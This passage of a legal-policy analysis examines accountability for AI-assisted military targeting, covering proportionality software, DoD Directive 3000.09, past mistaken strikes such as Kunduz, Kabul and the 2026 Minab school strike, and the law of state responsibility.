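Commanders can also use software in the proportionality judgment itself. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguishes software that supplies information, such as how many civilians are likely to be in an area, from software that recommends an answer, such as "proportionate". Armies already use programs that estimate civilian casualties, and a commander can consider such an estimate when making a judgment. But Woodcock argues that software that recommends an answer is unfit for judging proportionality, even if engineers can build it.

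The argument is that a camera can apply a speed limit, but proportionality requires discretion because no common unit exists for dead civilians and destroyed command posts. Commanders' sense of what is reasonable comes from training and experience they share with other commanders. A machine-learning program instead compares a new case with patterns in old data, and it may give weight to something irrelevant or none to a fact missing from its training data. Woodcock adds that the rule rests on the value of human life, which people grasp partly because they are themselves mortal. A commander who follows the program's recommendation would therefore replace the required judgment with something of another kind. Woodcock also considers it a mistake to ask only whether machines would produce fewer violations than people, because humanitarian law regulates the quality of decisions as well as their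 effects.

Woodcock's 2023 argument is partly out of date because it concerns programs that find statistical correlations. A current language model can read a whole target file, take account of an unusual fact in it and explain its answer in sentences, although the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. The point about values does not depend on the technology. It is a strong objection when a commander adopts the recommendation as his own decision, but a weaker one when he weighs the case first and then uses the program as a second opinion. A warning from the program that he had overlooked a school, for example, would improve his judgment.

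Woodcock is more accepting of software that only supplies information, but sees a risk that it settles the legal question without the commander noticing. If past strikes treated armed men of a certain age in a certain area as fighters, a program trained on those strikes may leave such men out of its count of civilians, and the commander will see a low number without knowing why. Woodcock does not expect commanders to understand every technical detail, but thinks they need at least a basic grasp of how the system works, an explanation of why it produced a given output, and a justification of how they used it.

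*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, takes a harder line, arguing that officers who approve a program's targets are only "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". But Article 57 requires them to verify the target, and they can do that without knowing why the program chose it, for example by looking at the building.

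The article also maintains that people cannot verify enough targets for a thousand strikes a day, the pace that US Central Command claimed in the war with Iran. But at two hours of staff time per target, 250 people could verify a thousand targets in one eight-hour shift. Staff can also examine fixed targets weeks ahead if somebody checks them again before the strike, a step that seems to have been missing at Minab.

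### What a court can see

Nobody can observe an officer deliberating, so judges rely on the target file, the log of what he opened and for how long, any reasons he wrote down, and the damage.

The trial of Ante Gotovina shows that the damage from an attack may prove little. Gotovina, a Croatian general, commanded the shelling of Knin and three other towns in August 1995, when Croatia retook territory from Serb separatists. The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges counted any shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at it, and treated those that landed farther away as evidence of unlawful attacks on the towns. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

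In November 2012 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. All five agreed that nothing in the evidence supported the figure of 200 metres. The majority held that, without that figure, the impact sites could not prove an unlawful attack, partly because the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles. The two dissenters thought the majority had dismissed too much, since the evidence still included an order to put the towns under fire. The majority also rejected the finding that shelling the apartment of the Serb leader Milan Martić had been disproportionate, because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage.

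Gotovina's case was a criminal trial, with the highest standard of proof, and an inquiry into a state's conduct could draw inferences more freely. But any investigator who reasons from results needs to know how much error to expect, and artillery tables or guesswork will not provide this for software. Test records might. Suppose tests show that 10 per cent of a program's proposals are wrong, and investigators find that 20 of 200 strikes hit the wrong building. The approvers then seem to have caught nothing. Had they stopped half the wrong proposals and none of the sound ones, about ten or eleven of the 200 strikes would have been wrong. (The comparison works only if the program performed in the war as it did in the tests.)

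An army could instead argue that such figures show its precautions are adequate. The committee on NATO's bombing wrote that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. It did not say how high the percentage must be, but a program with a one-in-ten error rate would have a weak case for meeting that standard.

For a single strike, investigators must rely mainly on the log, which is better evidence of neglect than of care. If the log shows that nobody opened the footage, nobody examined it, but footage that stayed open for five minutes may not have been watched. Written reasons help, unless staff paste the same sentence into every approval. These limits are a reason to prefer a legal duty to perform particular checks over a duty to think hard, because a check leaves a record and a court can establish whether it took place.

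### What national rules require

The best-known military standard for human involvement is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to the weapon's design, though critics and supporters quote it as if it bound the person who fires. A weapon complies if its operator could examine every target, even if he never does. A separate rule requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to act with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

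Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the one before it made clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. It also noted that this version replaced "shall", which normally signals an obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide.

The directive is more concrete elsewhere. Interfaces must make clear to trained operators which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them.

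Little of this would have helped the duty officer, because the directive covers only weapons, and a program that only proposes targets is not one. He would come under the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, which require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. It is doubtful how much these principles achieve. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported in October that, according to a congressional watchdog, officials admitted that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

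The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, the memorandum also required the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would protect people if a revision curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text.

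Congress has considered going further than the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, a means of stopping the system, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Those records would show why the program chose the block of flats, but they would show whether the officer looked at anything only if they also covered the officer's actions.

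The House committee's version is less detailed, but it covers software that the directive leaves out. It would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Dorsey and Bo have urged regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons in this way. A separate Democratic bill, the HALO Act, would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and require detailed records for later review, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. The final say is a matter of authorization, and the duty officer already had that authority. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails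 on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to put firm limits in the defence bill.

Elsewhere, the wording varies more than the substance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia was not among them. An officer could satisfy a duty of oversight by watching a screen with his hand near a stop button. "Judgment and care" comes closer to deliberation, but none of these phrases specifies what he must look at before he approves a strike.

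### The moral crumple zone

Demanding more deliberation from the approver risks making that person a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used in a paper first circulated in 2016. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a complex system they barely controlled fails, while the technology and the organization behind it escape blame.

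Elish's examples come from industry and aviation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Much of the blame fell on the operators. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots, who seldom flew by hand at that altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Press accounts stressed pilot error, though the autopilot's disconnection had left the pilots to fly the aircraft in an emergency, and reliance on automation had left them out of practice.

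Under a rule that requires only approval, the duty officer's signature makes him the decision-maker on paper, even though other people selected the building and his commander set how long he had to decide. A strict duty to deliberate could make matters worse for him, because he would be in breach for failing to do something the job left no time for.

He was not as helpless as the pilots, because he could have refused, or asked for the footage and let the queue grow. But Article 57 allows a fairer division of blame than one based on his signature alone. Very little was feasible for him in twenty seconds, but the people who planned the attacks could feasibly have given him more time, and the duty to verify binds them too.

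Just Security insists that a human must remain accountable "at the point of approval", which emphasizes approval over deliberation. Yet it also finds that the military lawyers who review American targets could not have caught the error at Minab if their review rested on the same outdated record, and that this suggests a systemic failure more than an individual one. Requiring more people to approve a target does not prevent such errors if they all rely on the same wrong record.

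### The rules compared

| Rule | What it mainly turns on | Position of someone who approves without examining the target |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: strike only military targets | Result, though the United States accepts a reasonable mistake | In breach if the target is civilian and the mistake was unreasonable |
| Verification (Article 57) | Quality of the process | In breach unless others made the feasible checks |
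| Choice of weapon and method (Article 57) | Quality of the process | In breach if feasible alternatives went unconsidered and would have reduced the harm |
| Proportionality | Quality of the process, measured against a reasonable commander; on the deliberative reading, deliberation too | Safe on the objective reading if a reasonable commander would have struck; on the deliberative reading, safe only if somebody weighed the harm |
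| Cancelling or suspending an attack (Article 57) | Quality of the process, since somebody must be in a position to notice | In breach if he could feasibly have kept watch and nobody did |
| War crime of attacking civilians | None of these: what the person intended and knew | Usually not guilty |
| Directive 3000.09, design of weapons | Quality of the process, long before any strike | Not affected |
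| Directive 3000.09, review by senior officials | Authorization | Not affected |
| Directive 3000.09, "appropriate care" by those who authorize or operate weapons | Deliberation, if care includes it | Probably in breach, but only where the system is a weapon |
| HALO Act (a bill) | Authorization, with records | Complies if he had the final say and the records exist |

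## Who has answered for mistaken strikes so far?

The duties to verify a target and to suspend an attack apply with or without software, and armed forces broke them long before Lavender or Maven existed. The consequences, if any, for those responsible are the baseline for judging what AI changes. If nobody answered for mistakes that people made after real deliberation, there was little accountability for software to remove.

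### A hospital, a car and two fuel tankers

Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). It killed 42 people, including 24 patients and 14 staff. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on their no-strike list of protected sites.

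Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted inquiry in April 2016. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the no-strike list in the aircraft's systems. Their target was another building, a few hundred metres away, that the Taliban had seized. After they moved off to avoid a missile, the coordinates they entered led to an open field. They looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. Just before firing they sent its position to headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the hospital was on it.

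The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. Penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command, and nobody faced a criminal charge. The inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the law of war. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because the term usually applies to intentional acts. Under the broader Galić standard, a prosecutor could have asked whether anyone recklessly ignored signs that the building was the wrong one. The families received $6,000 for each death.

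On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a drone crew and analysts followed a white Toyota in the city for about eight hours. They mistook the water containers it carried for explosives and fired a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

The Pentagon admitted the error on 17 September, after New York Times reporters had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. In November the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, called the strike an honest mistake and found no breach of the law, although a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Said blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. In December the defence secretary accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. Eight hours of surveillance had mostly strengthened a wrong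 belief, so long deliberation by an approver does not guarantee a sound decision.

Germany's best-known case is also from Kunduz. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein called in American aircraft against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, and the bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. Klein had relied on an informant who reported only insurgents at the site, and he turned down the pilots' offer to fly low and scatter the crowd first. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were there, and he later became a general.

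### Why mistakes seldom lead to punishment

Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained about 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen families had received condolence payments. The military attributed only 4 per cent of the cases it accepted to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of cases.

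In *Mistakes in War*, Khan and the law professor Oona Hathaway argue that many of these errors come from preventable failures that armed forces repeat, and that calling a strike a mistake does not settle whether it was lawful. Kunduz is an especially good example, because the missing list, the broken procedure and the inattentive headquarters were all faults that someone could have found before the gunship took off.

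The narrow definitions of war crimes only partly explain the record, because soldiers can also be charged with lesser offences under military law. In 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, mistook Canadian troops near Kandahar for attackers and bombed them, killing four. Military lawyers first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but a general eventually found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

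Iran went further after its air defences mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile in January 2020 and killed all 176 people on board. In 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the missile battery to 13 years in prison, and nine others to shorter terms. Many of the families rejected the trial as a way of protecting senior officials, so the verdict may reflect the need for a culprit more than fault. The case is a fair example of a moral crumple zone. Still, a state can punish a mistaken identification if it wants to, and the American military also had an offence it could have charged after Kunduz and Kabul. No court-martial ever examined whether the evidence would have supported a charge.

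### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the first such case in which AI's role became a central question. The fullest account of the morning is the Associated Press (AP) report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Some pupils were officers' children, and others came from local families in a town where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

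Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their father was coming. He left with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound.

Death counts differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out. The highest comes from Iranian state media, as quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station. Minab's prosecutor gave a lower count in April, which DeCamp (2026) repeated in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* on Antiwar.com.

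| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in KEYT | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | 168 | no separate figure |
| Asser Institute, March | at least 175 | most |
| Just Security, March | at least 165 | no separate figure |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name |

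The Airwars figure is the best supported, because its researchers spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name. All 123 children were 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 members of staff, one of them pregnant, and five parents. The prosecutor's total is almost the same. He counted 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, so the common description of the building as a girls' school is wrong.

### A note that never reached the target list

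Anyone who looked up the former base building's address would have found a school. The building gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website and social media accounts, Air Force Times notes, citing Reuters.

An American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, but the note went unseen and the relevant computer systems did not exchange information. The old entry, which described a naval facility, stayed in place. An American official told AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. One reason nobody corrected the entry, according to The New York Times (2026), is that the Defense Intelligence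 Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

A current no-strike list could have caught the error at a later stage. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Nobody has shown that the updated list would have included this school by February, but the cut removed one of the few checks that did not depend on the original database entry.

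The government had the information that would have saved the children for seven years. That matters less in a criminal court than it might seem, because prosecutors cannot combine what different people knew. The analyst who knew about the school had no reported part in the strike, and the planners did not know about the school. A person who relied on the no-strike list knowing it was unreliable would be closer to recklessness, but he would have accepted a risk to schools in general without thinking of this one.

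### What part did the software play?

The American military used AI heavily in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

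Press accounts differ even on Claude's general function. The Decoder reported that it suggested about a thousand targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The distinction may matter little to an officer reviewing a thousand points of interest.

The March reports on the school strike mostly blamed people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted unnamed sources who said so, and noted that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Marta Bo, writing for the Asser Institute, also thought Claude was unlikely to be the main cause, based on New York Times reporting that the strike had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-powered software. The Times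 also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame.

By the autumn, however, Bloomberg had reported that the military's unpublished inquiry found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and, in DeCamp's summary of the article, "an overreliance on AI". This account is second-hand and does not identify the AI or who relied on it. Still, it should carry more weight than the March reports, because the inquiry was nearly complete by then, while the March sources were speaking within weeks of the strike.

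The two versions are compatible. A person failed to update a record, which is human error. If others then trusted the record because it came from a system that usually worked, that is overreliance. An article in Lawfare focuses mostly on bad data, which AI can turn into bad strikes faster and in larger numbers. On that view, the software played a part in the targeting but did not invent the target. It is still unknown whether Maven displayed the age of the entry and whether anyone looked.

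Bo points out that such platforms let planners choose their datasets, flag old data and prompt further checks with recent images. If the school's entry did pass through Maven, the failure to set up these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. This is useful for accountability because particular people decide how to configure a system, usually long before a strike and without time pressure.

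### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon knew almost at once that it had hit the site, according to AP and Bloomberg. On 11 March the New York Times reported that investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. KEYT reported that an official attributed the later delay to the need to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

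In late June, President Trump said "I don't think it was us" and that he had not read the report. Hegseth promised to release it at the appropriate time. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) covered the demands for its publication in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, has complained that Congress was told too little. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not seem to have released it.

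By comparison, the admission about the Kabul strike took nineteen days. Technology does not easily explain the difference, since the same kind of military organization investigated both strikes and the Minab investigators apparently knew the main facts within weeks.

Nobody has announced any discipline over Minab. The inquiry is administrative, and an article in Just Security stresses that such inquiries are not criminal investigations. If one finds signs of a war crime, the matter should go immediately to military criminal investigators. The same article reports, from interviews with service members, that a commander's formal and informal signals affect what people consider worth investigating. Defence Secretary Hegseth celebrates lethality, and his staffing cuts may be among the causes of the strike, so he gives a fairly strong signal against investigating. The only proceeding aimed at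 a named official is political, a resolution to impeach Hegseth that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced in September. It cites the strike among other things.

### Breach and guilt at Minab

Lawyers who have written about the Minab strike mostly agree that the United States broke the rule on precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Bo and Orenstein, writing in Just Security, both find that officers failed to verify the target, and the evidence so far supports this.

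Bo and Orenstein disagree about individual responsibility. Bo thinks it is hard to deny intent or conscious risk-taking, while Orenstein sees mainly a systemic failure. AP's summer reporting favours Orenstein's view, at least for the planners. If the planners did not know the building was a school, how obvious it seemed to an outsider does not establish what they noticed. Bo wrote in March, before the story of the analyst's note came out.

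That leaves more senior people. Another Lawfare analysis argues that investigators should examine whether Hegseth's dismantling of civilian protection helped make the attack possible, and that individuals who were reckless enough may be guilty of a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) likewise described conditions under which the strike would be a recklessly launched, indiscriminate attack. It would be very difficult to prove from a staffing decision that Hegseth was reckless about this attack, because the risk he accepted was general.

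A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, weighed the evidence that the strike violated humanitarian law and addressed American accountability in a separate second part. The separation is sensible because an attack can be plainly unlawful even when it is unclear who should answer for it.

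### Do machines make it worse?

Kevin Jon Heller's argument that machines create no special accountability gap can now be tested against these cases. He holds that honest mistakes already go unpunished when humans do all the fighting, and that more accurate machines would make such mistakes rarer.

The record on convictions supports Heller. Nobody went to prison over the strikes on the hospital, the car or the tankers, although people had deliberated over all three and investigators could question them afterwards. Nobody is likely to go to prison over Minab either, and that would probably be true even if no AI had been involved.

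But criminal conviction is only one form of accountability. After the strike on the Kunduz hospital, the military established which crew members and staff had failed, and in what order, and disciplined sixteen of them. It could do this because people had made each of the decisive choices, could explain them, and had spoken to one another over the radio. If a program had matched the target description to the hospital, the inquiry would have depended on what the program recorded. Bo warns that the opacity of AI systems could seriously hamper such inquiries, and recommends better logs. Autonomous weapons therefore make this form of accountability harder, though an army can limit the problem by buying systems that keep usable records.

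The record also bears out two points in Bo's 2025 reply to Heller. The word "mistake" plainly did hide failures of a whole system at Kunduz and Minab. Khan's findings on misidentification also support Bo's doubts about official figures on human error, since the military's count came to less than a quarter of the share she found on the ground. (The two sets of strikes were not the same, so the comparison is rough.)

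Heller's point about more accurate machines also leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose that people pick 100 targets and get 10 wrong, and that a program with half the error rate lets the same army strike 1,000. The army now hits 50 wrong targets instead of 10, and nobody is likely to be punished for any of them. Whether mistaken strikes increase like this depends on how commanders use the time the software saves, and the pace of the war in Iran suggests that they use much of it to strike more.

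None of these cases involved a weapon known to have selected its own target, so they cannot settle the dispute about autonomous weapons. But they weaken an assumption both sides make, that the law on intent explains why so few people answer for mistakes. Military law could have covered negligence in Kunduz and Kabul, and the Pentagon could publish the Minab report without deciding whether anyone is guilty.

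## Is the state responsible whatever its officers thought?

Criminal law looks for a guilty person, and after most mistaken strikes it finds none. A state can owe reparation for the same strike even if every officer involved acted in good faith. The rules come mainly from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as custom that binds all states. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when:

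1. some conduct, whether an act or an omission, is attributable to that state;
2. the conduct breaches one of its international obligations.

Neither condition refers to anyone's state of mind. Fault matters only if the particular obligation requires it, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A responsible state must stop the conduct if it is continuing, guarantee where necessary that it will not recur, and make full reparation.

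### Whose conduct counts

Attribution is easy when a state's own forces run the software. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their official acts are its acts, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the duty officer had approved the strike on the block of flats in breach of a standing order to check every address, the strike would still be attributable to the state. Additional Protocol I also has a special rule for war, dating back to a Hague convention of 1907, that makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Lawyers disagree about whether "all acts" includes a soldier robbing a shop while on leave, but on any reading it covers an officer approving targets on duty.

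Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that attributing a breach to a state always depends on human conduct that helped to cause it. An operator who approves a program's proposals without being able to genuinely assess them may contribute too little to count. Boutin therefore bases attribution on the conduct of the people who chose to adopt and deploy the system, and does the same for air-defence batteries that fire automatically.

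A careless approval still seems to be human conduct. The officer pressed a button and failed to open the footage, and the 2001 articles cover omissions as well as acts. The point hardly matters for attribution, because the officer, the commander and the defence minister are all organs of the same state. Boutin's approach is more useful for the second condition, because it draws attention to earlier decisions that may themselves have been unlawful, such as fielding a program that nobody had tested on old records.

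Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also traces a machine's attack to the commander who used it. But Pacholska makes an exception for a future weapon that could change its own rules of operation. If such a weapon passed its tests and then failed, it would seem unfair to court-martial the commander, so Pacholska suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state. The worry about fairness is reasonable, but the remedy seems unnecessary, because a state can be responsible for its commander's act without anyone punishing the commander. Boutin discusses a similar construction and warns that it would support the idea that machines are moral agents.

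### Contractors and allies

Attribution is harder when someone outside the state runs the program. Suppose a company's engineers label buildings for the army in its operations room. Their work counts as the state's conduct if the law has given them governmental powers, or if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An engineer who follows the army's instructions for labelling buildings probably meets the second test. A company that wrote the software years ago and sold it does not, although the army's decisions to buy and use it are still acts of the state.

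When an armed group commits a violation, the dispute is over how much control a state must have had over the group to be responsible. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required effective control over the particular operation. The Yugoslavia tribunal later accepted overall control, meaning a role in organizing, coordinating or planning the group's military activity. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers overall control for groups that receive AI-enabled weapons, because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a given violation. That is a fair practical point, but in 2007 the ICJ rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

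Allies usually answer for their own forces, but a state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. Boutin gives the example of a state that sends an ally a list of possible targets, which the ally attacks without proper human approval. The state that sent the list becomes responsible once it knows this, perhaps because the same mistakes recur. Zigane believes that American aid to Israel already meets the conditions for responsibility, because Washington had learned from UN reports of Israeli violations involving AI. But one of Zigane's own conditions is that the aid was provided with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, and general support for a war does not establish that for any particular strike.

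### A duty of result or a duty of care?

The second condition, breach, causes most of the difficulty. Some duties require a result, so a state breaks them if it doesn't achieve that result, however hard it tried. Others require only reasonable care. The duty to verify a target is a duty of care, because it requires only what is feasible. Lawyers disagree about distinction, the rule that civilians and civilian buildings must not be "the object of attack". If it is a duty of result, a state breaks it whenever its forces bomb a civilian building by mistake. If making civilians the object of attack implies meaning to hit them, an honest mistake is not a breach.

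Pacholska tests the rule on an imaginary base near a front line, guarded by a system that detects people approaching with weapons. Villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, walk towards the base and ignore lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they do so, and he authorizes fire. Pacholska finds no breach of distinction, provided that no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without separate confirmation, and she finds that the state has broken the rules on both precautions and distinction.

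Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, has defended the same position on honest and reasonable mistakes. One of the arguments, Pacholska reports, is that states often pay the victims of such mistakes without admitting responsibility, which suggests that they see no violation. Pacholska calls this argument feeble because governments pay in the same way after obvious violations. Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah also argued in a 2021 court submission that "directing" an attack implies some intent, which a reasonable mistake could negate.

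Pacholska also cites case law and state practice. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up to settle claims from their 1998–2000 war, dismissed a shelling claim after finding no sign that Eritrea meant to target civilians. In 2017 the English High Court described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Under New Zealand's military manual, an attack is not unlawful if the commander honestly believed the place was a military target. Israel and the United States take broadly similar positions.

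The two decisions are weaker support than they seem. The commission looked for an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct", and mentioned indiscriminate attacks as well as deliberate ones. The English court was deciding a different question, about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and Pacholska concedes that the court's remark was arguably incidental.

The wording of Additional Protocol I gives some support to the stricter view. The Protocol adds "wilfully" when it defines the grave breach of attacking civilians, a word that would be largely redundant if the basic rule already required intent. Just Security likewise treats the mistake about the school in Minab as irrelevant to military necessity, because a wrong classification does not turn a school into a military target. On balance, the text favours a duty of result, but the practice of several powerful states supports an exception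 for reasonable mistakes. No international court has clearly settled the matter.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the exception covers only mistakes made despite all feasible checks, a condition included in Milanovic's definition of an honest and reasonable mistake. The strike on the block of flats fails this condition because nobody opened the footage, and the Minab strike almost certainly fails it too. According to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), it is doubtful that a good-faith mistake there broke the rule of distinction, but the strike almost certainly broke the rule on precautions.

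Bo and colleagues report that, in the American view, unintended harm from an equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation, whereas Switzerland holds states responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm even when the weapon malfunctions. The 2001 articles on state responsibility excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event prevents it from complying, unless it had assumed the risk. A program that gets one target in ten wrong, as it did in its tests, has not malfunctioned, and an army that used it knowing that rate would have trouble arguing that the next error was unforeseen.

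### The bombs on Mekele

The clearest decision on a targeting error concerns Eritrea's air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele on 5 June 1998. Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport, which was a lawful target. The first strafed the airport and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about five o'clock the third bombed the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. The fourth hit the same neighbourhood about an hour later. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

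Ethiopia argued that two crews could not have made the same error by chance, so the attack must have been deliberate. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's 2004 *Partial Award* on this front acknowledged the "long odds" but rejected the conclusion, reasoning that Eritrea had good reason to use its few planes against the stronger Ethiopian air force and no reason to invite reprisals against its own towns. Inexperienced staff had programmed the aircraft's computers, which timed the release of the bombs. The commission thought it possible that both computers held the same inaccurate targeting data, or that the fourth pilot had aimed at the smoke from the third attack.

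The commission held Eritrea liable without ever finding out which explanation was true. It applied Article 57, on precautions, and did not find a breach of distinction. It accepted the choice of target, the choice of weapon and the use of inexperienced pilots, because Eritrea had few others. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which showed "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had also done almost nothing afterwards. A senior officer questioned the third pilot, who said he had hit his target, but did not question the fourth, and nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers.

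Eritrea refused to identify the pilots, so the commission drew adverse inferences, as the ICJ had done in 1949 in a case about mines in the Corfu Channel. When one side has all the evidence and withholds it, judges may assume that the evidence would not have helped that side.

The award's reasoning applies well to AI-assisted targeting. Two approvers who rely on one stale database are in the same position as two pilots with the same bad coordinates, and a state that cannot explain its software's error may still be liable for it. The dispute over distinction also matters less, because the breach of precautions made Eritrea liable for all the deaths, injuries and damage that the two runs caused. But the commission inferred carelessness from a very high failure rate, two runs in three. One wrong building in a campaign of a thousand strikes would not support the same inference without other evidence,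 such as a log.

The commission finished its work in August 2009, eleven years after the bombing. It put a monetary value on the harm at Mekele, MyJoyOnline reported, but once it had offset the two sides' claims, Eritrea owed a net sum of only about $10 million for the whole war.

### From Flight MH17 to The Hague

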